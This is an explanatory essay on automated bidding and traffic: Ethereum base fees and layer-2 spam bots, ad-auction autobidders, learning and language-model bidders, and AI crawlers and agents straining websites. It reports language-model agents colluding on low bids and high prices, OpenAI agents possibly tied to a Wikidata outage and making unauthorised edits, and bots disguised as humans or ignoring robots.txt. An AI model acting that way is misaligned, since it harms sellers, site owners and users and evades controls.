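In August 2021 Ethereum changed how it charges for space in a block. Every transaction must now pay at least a base fee per unit of gas, which the network recalculates after each block:

next base fee = current base fee × [1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target)]

A block can be at most twice the target size. A full block therefore raises the fee by 12.5%, an empty block lowers it by 12.5%, and a block exactly on target leaves it unchanged.

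Suppose the base fee is 20 gwei and the target is 15 million units of gas, as it was in 2021. The first block is full and uses 30 million, so the fee rises by one eighth, or 12.5%, to 22.5 gwei. The second uses 10 million, a third below the target, so the fee falls by one eighth of a third, or about 4.2%, to about 21.6 gwei.

Like TCP's halving rule, the base fee rule adjusts demand step by step without anyone knowing how much capacity each user wants. A TCP sender can ignore the halving rule, but a transaction that does not offer the base fee cannot enter the block. Users whose transactions are worth less than the fee wait or give up. The rule is not designed to give users equal shares.

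The fee can lag behind a sudden rise in demand. If it starts at a tenth of the level needed to bring demand down to the target, it takes about 20 full blocks to catch up, or four minutes at today's rate of one block every 12 seconds. Until then, users compete by adding tips.

Bots also still compete for position through tips. Block producers keep the tips, but the network destroys the base fee so that they cannot profit by filling blocks with their own transactions to push it up. Before the change, Flashbots estimated that MEV would rise from 2.9% to 3.4% of miners' revenue because other income would fall. The base fee limits total demand but does not determine which of two bots competing for the same opportunity gets it.

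It also offers little protection when capacity is plentiful. If every block uses half the target, the fee falls by 6.25% per block and is down by more than 99.8% after 100 blocks. At that point, an agent loses almost nothing by sending requests that are very unlikely to succeed.

### Bot spam on low-fee networks

This happened on several "layer 2" networks, which process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. These networks usually keep pending transactions private to protect users from sandwich attacks. This also stops bots from seeing a price difference before the block containing it is finished. Many bots therefore send a small program that checks prices when the network runs it and trades only if it finds a profit.

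Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, a June 2025 report by Robert Miller, examined one such bot on Base, a layer 2 network run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. One successful trade made $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. For each success, the bot sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. Together they used about 132 million units of gas for a result that could have taken 200,000.

If every successful trade left the same ten cents, the bot could fail 350 times per success and still make money, as long as each failure cost less than about 0.03 cents. The business made sense for its owner, but the network did about 650 times more work than the trade required.

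In February 2025, spam bots used about 56% of the gas on Base but paid only 14% of the fees. Base had increased the gas it processed from 15 million to 26 million units per second since November 2024, yet the amount left for other users stayed at roughly 12 million. Two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the spam. Flashbots concluded that MEV had become the main limit on expanding blockchain capacity, and proposed a new kind of auction that it was developing.

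Other measurements confirm that bots used a great deal of capacity, but the totals depend on what counts as spam. Flashbots counted transactions that checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* counted a particular kind of arbitrage, including successful trades, and attributed to it 51% of gas on Base, 55% on Optimism and 7% on Arbitrum in early 2025. Wu and Öz point out in *To Wait or To Probe* that blind guesses are also hard to count, because on the blockchain they look the same as failed transactions from bots that found an opportunity before sending a transaction but lost the race for it.

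Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that spam used around a quarter of gas on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. Category Labs, which develops software for a rival blockchain called Monad, modelled bots that keep sending transactions until another attempt would be unprofitable. If an opportunity is worth V and each attempt costs c, the bots together send about V/c attempts, provided there is room for them. A ten-cent opportunity would therefore attract about 100 attempts if each cost 0.1 cents, or 1,000 if each cost 0.01 cents.

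When space is scarce, competition from users keeps the price too high for most blind attempts. As an operator adds capacity and the price falls, spam takes a growing share of each addition. Base repeatedly raised its capacity between March 2024 and April 2025, and over that period gas used by spam grew 122-fold while other use grew 11-fold.

Base then tried two remedies. In June 2025 it cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days spam fell by 34%, but other use also fell, by 24%. In December 2025 it introduced a minimum gas price, which it later raised in several steps. Spam's share of gas fell from about 26% to below 9% over the following months, while other use held steady or grew. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026), the full research paper, notes that other factors may have contributed to the decline.

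The minimum price was the better-targeted measure because it raised the bots' costs far more than other users'. Raising the price of an attempt from 0.03 cents to 0.3 cents makes 350 failures cost more than a dollar, well above a ten-cent prize, while someone making a single payment would barely notice the increase. Such a minimum also covers some of the cost of processing a request even when there is no queue. Proposals to charge AI agents for web access include the same idea.

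Other networks have made similar changes. Arbitrum raised its minimum price and Aptos introduced one. Monad charges for all the gas a transaction reserves, even if it uses less, because bots tend to reserve a lot in case they find a trade and use little of it when they fail.

The order in which a network processes transactions also affects spam. If it processes them roughly in order of arrival, a bot pays the same for any position and can spread its attempts throughout the block. If higher bidders go first, early positions cost more. In the model, putting higher bidders first reduces spam when many users also pay to be early, but can slightly increase it when none do.

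Category Labs also disputes that spam will consume all the capacity a network adds. In its model, if user demand and capacity grow together, spam's share rises at first and then levels off. Base's growth before 2025 looked worse because its capacity had grown faster than demand and it had no effective minimum price.

Even with a minimum price, bots have to guess because they cannot see the trades they want to follow. Flashbots proposes running bots inside secure hardware that lets them read waiting transactions but stops them from leaking the information or trading ahead of users. The bots could then find opportunities without sending hundreds of test transactions, and bid openly for the place immediately after a user's trade. But the auction takes time, which would limit how fast a network that adopted it could produce blocks.

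## Automated bidding in advertising auctions

When someone searches the web for "car insurance", the search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page. Software has placed many of the bids since the early 2000s. Like the bots that bid for places in Ethereum's blocks, the first bidding programs kept outbidding one another by small amounts, but their bids regularly dropped before climbing again. Today's programs mostly bid to meet a target that the advertiser sets, and they can waste advertising space in a different way. In simulations, programs that learn from experience have also settled on low bids that reduce the seller's revenue.

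### The climb and fall of early bids

Overture, then called GoTo, began auctioning search advertisements in 1997. An advertiser named a price per click for a search term and paid that price whenever somebody clicked. The highest bidder got the top position, and advertisers could change their bids at any time.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Some advertisers used a program that raised their bid a cent at a time to get the highest position they could afford. Once a rival's bid passed an advertiser's maximum, the program cut the bid to a cent above the third-place bid. The rival's program then cut its bid to a cent above that, and both programs started raising their bids again. On a chart, the bids formed a sawtooth pattern, which appeared for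 most keywords and at most times.

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gives an example of why the bids could not settle. A page has two advertising slots. The top one gets 200 clicks an hour and the other gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C, and C bids $2.00.

| Bid number | Advertiser | Bid | Reason |
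|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | $2.01 | Beats C and secures a slot |
| 2 | A | $2.02 | Takes the top slot |
| 3 | B | $2.03 | Takes it back |
| … | | | |
| 99 | B | $2.99 | Takes it back again |
| 100 | A | $3.00 | Takes the top slot |
| 101 | B | $2.01 | The top slot is no longer worth the price |
| 102 | A | $2.02 | Still enough for the top slot |

B stops bidding for the top slot at that point because the second slot has become more profitable. B can bid $2.01 for the second slot and gain 100 × (4 − 2.01) = $199 an hour. The top slot gains B less than that at any price above $3.005. B would need to bid $3.01 to regain it, and would then gain 200 × (4 − 3.01) = $198 an hour.

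Advertisers also benefited from changing their bids faster than their rivals. Suppose A has a fast program, while B and C change their bids by hand once a day. B has no reason to bid more than $2.01, because A's program would outbid any higher offer almost at once, leaving B to pay more for the same second slot. The search engine then earns at most $2.02 per click, even if a click is worth far more to A and B. Advertisers therefore had reason to spend money on faster programs, as trading firms do on faster connections.

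The cycles put advertisements in the wrong order. The advertiser who valued the top position most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two were competing for it.

The loss of revenue is less certain. Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's income with what it might have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each advertiser pays for the value that others lose because of its presence. In the example, A would pay $600 an hour, because without A, B would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and C would get 100 clicks worth $2 each. Advertisers in a VCG auction do best by bidding what a click is worth to them, so they have no reason to keep adjusting their bids.

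Overture's records did not include what a click was worth to each advertiser, so Edelman and Ostrovsky used the advertiser's highest bid of the week as an estimate. They estimated that a VCG auction would have raised revenue by 7% to 9% for popular keywords, which had at least ten bidders on average, but would have earned about a third less across all keywords. They considered the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders was growing. They also regarded their estimates as lower bounds, since an advertiser's highest bid may be below its true value.

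### Charging the next-highest bid

Google introduced a simpler remedy in February 2002, and Overture later adopted it. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below, plus a small increment, usually a cent. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction.

Lowering a bid no longer reduces the price an advertiser pays unless it also moves the ad to a lower position. If A, B and C bid $10, $4 and $2, then A pays about $4 per click and B about $2. A gains $1,200 an hour from 200 clicks at $10 − $4 each, and would gain $800 in the second slot. B would have to pay $10 per click to take the top slot, so neither has reason to change its bid. The search engine earns $1,000 an hour, compared with $605 to $899 when A's and B's bids were cycling.

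Bidding one's true value is not always best under this rule. If the second slot received 180 clicks instead of 100, A would gain 180 × (10 − 2) = $1,440 there, more than in the top slot, so it would do better to bid less than $4.

Charging the next-highest bid did not end all cycling. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks in 2005, when both Google and Yahoo (by then Overture's owner) used the new rule. On both sites, the median time before the top advertiser changed was 14 minutes. The researchers could not see the bids, so some changes may have had technical causes. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* also found signs of cycles in detailed bidding records from two search engines, and argued that cycles could arise under either pricing rule. However, Edelman and colleagues cite work by Hal Varian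 in which a model of stable bidding described Google's prices reasonably well.

Yahoo also limited how often a program could change a bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky doubted that such limits would eliminate strategic bidding, and warned that the limits might stop advertisers from responding to real changes in demand or even make collusion easier.

### Autobidders and their targets

Advertisers on Overture had to choose a maximum bid for every keyword, whereas a modern autobidder works out the bids from a goal the advertiser states. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes three common kinds of goal.

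- Budget: get as many clicks as possible for a fixed sum per day.
- Target cost per acquisition: get as many sales or sign-ups as possible, as long as their average cost stays below a set amount.
- Target return on ad spend: the same, but counting how much each sale is worth.

The software estimates what each advertising opportunity is worth and multiplies all the estimates by the same number to get its bids. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, in *Autobidding with Constraints* (2019), proved that this method is optimal if and only if honest bidding is the best strategy in the auction. The right multiplier is hard to find because it depends on future prices.

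One solution is to adjust the multiplier after every auction. If an advertiser has $100 to spend over 1,000 auctions, the autobidder aims to spend an average of ten cents per auction. It lowers the multiplier after spending more than that and raises it after spending less. According to the survey, Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur showed in 2019 that the total shortfall, compared with bidding with perfect foresight, grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. With four times as many auctions, the total shortfall doubles, so the shortfall per auction halves. That guarantee assumes prices follow a fixed random pattern, which may not hold when rival autobidders adjust their bids too.

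### How much value autobidders can waste

A target for average cost lets an autobidder use savings on one advertisement to overpay for another. Suppose a hotel and a florist compete for two advertisements, one shown to people looking for rooms and one to people looking for flowers. The room advertisement is worth $100 to the hotel and nothing to the florist. The flower advertisement is worth $100 to the florist and $1 to the hotel. Each autobidder tries to win as much total value as possible without spending more than that total, and each winner pays the next-highest bid.

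The hotel gets the room advertisement for free because nobody else wants it. Its autobidder can then multiply its values by 102 and bid $102 for the flower advertisement. If the florist bids $100, the hotel wins and pays $100 for something worth $1 to it. The hotel still meets its target because it gets $101 of value for $100 in total. The florist cannot outbid the hotel, since it would have to pay $102 for an advertisement worth $100 to it. The two advertisements together produce $101 of value, when $200 was possible.

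*Autobidding with Constraints* proved that if all advertisers use optimal autobidders with targets of this kind in a VCG auction, the total value in any stable outcome is at least half the maximum. Economists express this as a "price of anarchy" of 2, the ratio of the best possible value to the value in the worst stable outcome. The example almost reaches that limit, but the bound does not measure how much value real auctions lose.

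*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) describes a learning algorithm that preserves the guarantee of one half even if the bids never settle, provided that every autobidder uses the algorithm.

Budgets complicate the comparison because researchers usually count an advertiser's value only up to the amount it could pay. Suppose ten advertisers each have a budget of $1 and want the same ad slot, which is worth $10 to each. Giving the slot to one of them counts as $1, while dividing it equally would count as $10. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) proved that this gap can be as large as the number of bidders, so a guarantee depends heavily on whether the ideal allocation can split slots. The difference should matter less when each slot costs a tiny part of an advertiser's budget.

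A platform can reduce the waste by favouring advertisers who value an advertisement most. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) describes adding c times each advertiser's value to its bid before ranking the bids. The price of anarchy falls to (2 + c)/(1 + c), or 1.5 when c is 1. With c at 1, the florist's $100 bid counts as $200, and the hotel would have to pay $199 to win. It could not pay that much and still meet its target, so the florist would get the flower advertisement.

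This requires the auction to know the advertisers' values, which it may not know if another company runs the bidding software. The 2022 paper therefore also studied auctions that use only the bids, and found that adding some randomness to the choice of winner improves on the VCG result.

### Learning bidders that settle on low bids

Bidding programs can also compete too little. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learning programs bidding for an item worth 1 to each. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and learned only from their own results. They couldn't communicate, and their only record of past bids was a running estimate of how profitable each possible bid was.

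After a million auctions, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 when the winner paid the losing bid, but 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid. This matters because some advertising markets have returned to charging winners their own bids, as Google's display advertising exchange did in 2019 and Twitter did for mobile apps in 2020.

Suppose both programs bid 0.30 and each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.35. One tries 0.35, wins every auction and makes 0.65. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each then makes an average of 0.325, less than the 0.35 it recorded when both bid 0.30. Both try lower bids again, and if they do so at about the same time, they return to 0.30 or below.

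When the winner pays the losing bid, it saves nothing by bidding just above its rival, so this incentive to bid low is absent. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, including that the programs had failed to find profitable higher bids. Letting the programs try only neighbouring bids made little difference, but pushing them to explore lower bids led to low bidding under both payment rules.

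The best remedy in the simulations was to tell both programs the lowest bid that would have won. A program that moves from 0.30 to 0.35 then learns after each auction that 0.30 would have lost, so its estimate for 0.30 falls and it does not go back. With this information, bids rose to about 0.90. Google started giving it to bidders when it changed its payment rule in 2019.

Other measures helped less. A minimum price of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids but left many just above that price. Adding a third bidder made low bidding less common, but low bidding returned when the programs put more weight on future profits.

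Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more information could backfire with more capable programs, because a program that remembers both sides' recent bids might use them to take turns winning with its rival. Their bidders also had identical, unchanging values, unlike real advertisers. Theory does not settle the matter either. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that no earlier theoretical result had shown that simple learning programs reach competitive prices when winners pay their own bids.

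### Language models as bidders

Telling bidders the lowest winning bid did not reliably prevent low bidding by language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents this information in repeated auctions where the winner paid its own bid, and instructed both to maximise long-run profit. In half of the 24 runs, the prompt included the statement that lower bids lead to lower payments. Each agent's profit in those runs averaged 11.5% of the item's value, which is what each would earn if both always bid 77% of the value. In the other half, the prompt instead included the statement that higher bids are more likely to win, and the average profit was 0.6%. Both statements are true and neither mentions cooperation, so an advertiser could cause low bidding without intending to.

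The researchers ran the auctions in March 2024. In February 2026 they repeated a related experiment, in which agents set prices for goods, with the much newer GPT-5.2. The agents still set prices well above the competitive level.

Low bids can also be mistakes. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in seven kinds of auction. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid the item's full value. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid less, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid more, as people do. GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasoned at length before answering, followed the theoretically best strategy almost exactly. Such mistakes should become rarer as advertisers adopt stronger models, but better reasoning would not necessarily prevent collusion.

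Shah and colleagues also simulated an online marketplace like eBay. When auctions closed at a fixed time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction. A platform can therefore spread out agents' requests by removing the advantage of acting last.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acted as both buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not always less collusive than groups using one model, although Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers.

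Even without collusion, similar bids cost the seller money. When two bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winning bid averages 2/3 if they are independent and 1/2 if they are always identical. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who examines bidders one at a time cannot tell the difference.

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for correlated bidding among 60 agents built from 20 models. Once they removed the part of each bid that the item's details could explain, the remainder had a correlation of 0.053 between agents using the same model and almost exactly zero between agents using different models. The overlap in models' wrong answers to test questions therefore did not carry over to this part of their bids.

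A correlation of 0.053 is small. If bids follow a bell curve, it reduces the higher bid's average lead over a typical bid by less than 3%. The correlation weakened when the models were set to give more varied answers, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that trend is statistically significant.

Shared information can have a much larger effect. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), language models bid on behalf of two brands that wanted to advertise in chatbot conversations. Both bidders received the same signal of consumer demand, and their bids for a given query had a correlation of 0.66. In a further test, the correlation was 0.78 when the agents were prompted to judge the conversation but only 0.06 when they were prompted to do a calculation. Xu and colleagues had removed the effect of shared information before measuring, so the two findings are compatible. They suggest that the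 information agents receive, and how their owners tell them to use it, can matter more than whether they share a vendor.

For the same reason, correlated bids are poor evidence of collusion. In the Ethereum auctions that Xu and colleagues examined, honest bidders' bids were so correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have missed any correlation below about 0.50. Xu and colleagues recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect collusion.

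All these experiments used artificial markets, and some left out competitors' reactions. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (November 2026), a study of small reasoning models, took its prices from a simulated advertising market with 48 autobidders. It scored each bid against prices the autobidders had already set, so competitors could not react to the bid, a limitation it shares with backtests of trading agents.

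### Platforms that run both the auction and the bidding software

Most major advertising platforms offer their own autobidders, so rival advertisers may use agents from the same vendor, which also runs the auction and sets its rules. The vendor can see every bid and fix problems that no advertiser could fix alone, as Google did when it changed how much winners pay and what it tells losing bidders.

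But the platform's income may depend on the problem. In the example of the hotel and the florist, the platform earns $100 from the wasteful outcome. If both advertisers had bid what each advertisement was worth to them, the platform would have earned $1 and the hotel's profit would have been $100 instead of $1, even though the hotel's autobidder met its target in both cases.

A target can also give the platform much of what an advertiser would otherwise save. If a shop accepts an average cost of $20 per sale and its autobidder is averaging $12, the autobidder will keep buying more expensive advertisements until the average reaches $20 or no more sales are available. The shop can lower its target to $15, but it may lose sales to rivals. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, treat such choices as a second game on top of the auction, in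 which advertisers compete through the budgets and other limits they give the platform's software.

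## AI crawlers and agents on public websites

The owner of a public website has much less control over visiting software than an advertising platform has over bidding software, for which it writes the rules. The website owner pays for the servers and network connections, and AI companies' programs read the pages, usually without any contract. Programs from many vendors share the site's capacity with one another and with human readers.

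| Program | What it does | When it sends requests | What the site may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Copies pages in bulk to train models | On the vendor's schedule, so it could slow down or wait | Little, unless the vendor pays |
| Fetcher | Retrieves a page to answer a user's question | When a user asks | A link in the answer, and perhaps a visit |
| Acting agent | Clicks links, fills in forms and buys things for a user | While it works on the user's task | A sale or a booking |

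Vendors also run crawlers that build indexes for AI search. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon give their training, search and fetching bots different names, so a site can allow one and block another. An agent that works through an ordinary browser uses none of these names.

### How much traffic comes from AI

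In June 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for nearly a fifth of the web, reported that bots had overtaken people and now made 57.5% of requests, according to HotHardware's *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans*, which attributes the surge to AI agents. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* gives reasons for caution. The figure covers only requests for web pages. A person's browser also requests the images and scripts on each page, so people probably make a larger share of all requests. Many bots also have nothing to do with AI. In 2025, AI bots made an average of only 4.2% of page requests, while other bots were already making more page requests than people at the start of the year.

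DataDome, a security company, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI programs on its network in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter. It calls them all "AI agent traffic", but two Meta crawlers made almost half of the requests. Agents using browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. September's figure was about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI programs.

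Another security firm, HUMAN Security, found a similar pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI traffic in the firm's data, while traffic from agents that take actions had grown nearly 80-fold (7,851%) in a year. Such fast growth usually means the starting volume was very small.

Cloudflare and DataDome both sell tools for managing bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about bots. Each also measures only the traffic it handles. Their figures are good evidence that AI traffic is growing and that crawlers cause most of it, but weaker evidence of how much of all web traffic comes from AI.

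### Wikimedia's costs

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, does not sell bot-management products. Its bandwidth use for images, video and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, mainly because bots were copying pictures to train AI models. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots generated about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

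Bots cost more to serve than people because they request more obscure pages. Wikimedia stores copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to readers. If a thousand people in one region read the same article, the nearest data centre may have to fetch it from a central one only once. A crawler that requests a thousand obscure articles may cause a thousand fetches. Together, the two percentages suggest that a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive to serve.

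Steady crawling also uses up spare capacity. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his Wikipedia article received 2.8 million views in one day without trouble. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. People caused this surge, but crawlers were already using some of the capacity needed to absorb it. A few connections filled up for about an hour, and some readers' pages loaded slowly until engineers rerouted the traffic.

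In March 2026 Wikimedia announced limits on requests to its APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to get data. About a third of API requests did not identify their sender. Anonymous users would get low limits and identified users higher ones, while bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteers would be exempt. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), this reversed Wikimedia's earlier suggestion that bots stay logged out, because it can more easily store and reuse its answers to anonymous requests.

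### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Researchers and developers use the Wikidata Query Service to search the database of facts behind Wikipedia. On 7 May 2026, scrapers began to overload the service at one of Wikimedia's two main data centres. Two safeguards then spread the problem, according to the engineers' notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026).

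1. The scrapers' queries overloaded the database, and many other users' queries timed out.
2. The service started refusing requests, including those from the program that supplied it with new edits.
3. Without those updates, its data became out of date.
4. Wikidata's main site automatically limits requests when the query service falls behind, so it began turning users away too.

At the worst point, half of outside queries timed out and six servers had data more than 20 hours old, according to a Wikimedia incident report cited in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

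The engineers restricted the most aggressive users on Friday 8 May, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had identified those users from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and the sample had missed a scraper. On Monday they found it in the query service's own logs and blocked it, and timeouts returned to normal. Samples like this can easily miss a program that sends relatively few requests, even if each request is demanding.

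In October Wikimedia said that OpenAI's agents were possibly connected to the outage. The agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. The engineers did not name any operator in their notes from May, so how much the agents contributed to the outage remains uncertain. Wikimedia also found that the agents' activity went beyond ordinary requests and included unauthorised edits, some of them potentially malicious.

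### One owner's logs

Small sites face the same problem with fewer engineers. PatronView, a database of American philanthropists, has 1.5 million profile pages. In one week of summer 2026, its server delivered 1.28 million pages, but its visitor counter recorded only 5,977 page views, or less than 0.5%. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) explains that the counter records only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, which almost no bots do. Some people's browsers block such counters, but even if the counter missed nine out of ten human page views, people would have accounted for less than 5% of the pages delivered.

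Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover every profile on the site in about 13 days, but it had never sent the site a visitor. Anthropic's crawlers read about 35,000 pages for each visitor that its Claude chatbot sent. Cloudflare had reported a ratio of 3,000 pages per visitor for Anthropic's crawlers more generally.

The busiest day was 22 April, when 3.6 million requests arrived from 361,844 internet addresses, nearly all in China. That is an average of 42 requests a second, but only about ten per address, so a daily limit of 100 requests per address would have made little difference. It is not clear from these figures who ran the bots or whether they were collecting data for AI.

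The owner first used robots.txt, a file for asking bots to stay away, and then added firewall rules and an automatic test meant to separate people from bots. Many of the bots in the April flood passed the test, so the owner blocked all visitors from China, and later from Vietnam and Singapore. The blocks did PatronView little harm, because about 96% of its search traffic comes from the United States. An international site such as Wikipedia could not do the same without shutting out many of its readers.

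PatronView's own data come from scraping public documents, as its owner admits, though only a few times a year.

### Blocks and disguises

Blocking bots by name stops those that identify themselves honestly, but some operators disguise their bots. In May and June 2025, Wikipedia seemed to have an unusually high number of human readers, a large share of them in Brazil. According to heise's *Wikipedia*, Wikimedia improved its detection system and then concluded that much of the increase came from bots built to look human.

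Sites respond to disguised bots with stricter tests, which also block more people. Suppose 1,000 people and 10,000 bots visit a site whose test blocks 90% of the bots and 1% of the people. The site lets in 1,000 bots and loses 10 readers. The bots' operators then improve their disguises. To keep blocking 90% of the bots, the site adopts a stricter test that blocks 5% of the people. It still lets in 1,000 bots but now loses 50 readers.

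Site owners may not notice when people give up at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for bots. Only 0.24% of the PatronView visitors who received one solved it. The owner attributes this to bots not even trying. That probably explains most of the unsolved CAPTCHAs, but we can't tell from the figure how many people also gave up.

Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, their slides for the IETF, that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot, and that limits aimed at abusive bots can affect everyone who reuses Wikimedia's content, including operators of well-behaved bots. They also report that several teams at one large company may collect the same data without the company realising it. Some of the excess traffic is therefore duplicated, and a vendor could cut it without giving anything up.

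### The closures of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, several large companies blocked agents acting for their customers. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and said the agent's continued access violated the site's policies. Delta Air Lines stopped agents from booking tickets, while the banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab kept them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Yelp admitted only agents that paid for its data, Slashdot reported, and users found that their agents could no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak.

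Companies gave security, site policy and payment as their reasons, not overload. Muse made 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability, only about 28 a second across all the sites DataDome protects. But in a sample of its traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, where a mistake can do more harm than an extra page view.

According to Mark Neely's October 2026 commentary on the closures, Meta replied that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. This is a good argument against treating Muse like a training crawler, but a site may still not benefit from every visit. An agent that compares prices at 20 shops before buying one pair of shoes gives 19 of them extra work and no sale. Shops may also object to losing direct contact with customers and the chance to show them advertisements and other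 products.

Neely suggests the blocks may be a bargaining position, or the start of a lasting division between sites that admit agents and sites that don't. Some evidence supports bargaining. Yelp has already stated its condition, and Meta has made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers that let Muse shop on their sites. Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents more generally. Private agreements give a retailer a known contact when something goes wrong, but a small vendor may struggle to negotiate hundreds of them.

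### Robots.txt

Robots.txt is a text file in which website owners list the bots they do not want and the pages bots should avoid. It works only if owners write the rules and vendors choose to follow them, because the file cannot block a bot that ignores it. Vendors that ignore the rules can keep collecting data that compliant vendors give up. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore the file.

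Cloudflare has tried to make such rules easier to use. Since July 2025 it has blocked training crawlers by default on newly added sites, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). In July 2026 it gave site owners separate controls for search, training and agent bots. The "agent" category covers bots acting for users, so it includes both fetchers and agents that act on pages. *Say it once* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a tool introduced in August that keeps a site's robots.txt file consistent with the settings its owner has chosen.

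Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI, and a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. According to eWeek's *Deadline Set*, Cloudflare had planned to judge such crawlers by all their uses from 15 September, so a site that refused AI training could have ended up blocking Googlebot. Cloudflare dropped that part of the plan. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) describes a new arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets site owners refuse training and stay in search.

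Google and Apple already honour sites' refusals of AI training (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). Microsoft's Bing plans to honour the robots.txt rule from early 2027. About 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, and less than 1% block search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*).

This rule may protect a publisher's work, but it does little to reduce the load on the publisher's servers, because Googlebot still fetches the page for search. The rule only restricts what Google may do with the copy.

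Robots.txt is even less useful against agents that take actions on a site. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon had no bot name to list when it wanted to exclude Meta's Muse, so it relied on its conditions of use.

### Signed agent identity

Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the IETF, would let a site check which company operates a bot. The company creates two linked digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its bot signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor that copies the bot's name cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

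Signatures can identify a bot's operator only if vendors sign their requests and websites, or companies such as Cloudflare that protect them, check the signatures. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Cloudflare were early adopters in 2025. A signature does not prove that the bot is behaving well, and it does not necessarily identify the user, although some wider proposals for agent identity would.

If only some vendors sign their agents' requests, a site can give those agents higher limits, much as Wikimedia does for identified API users. It cannot refuse all unsigned requests without also blocking people, whose browsers don't sign requests. An unsigned agent in an ordinary browser may still pass for a person.

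Vendors' incentive to sign therefore depends on how sites treat signed agents. If a signature brings faster access, vendors gain from signing. If sites mainly use signatures to decide which agents to block, a vendor that signs loses customers to one that stays anonymous. Vendors have reason to worry about the second outcome after the closures of autumn 2026.

### Payment per crawl

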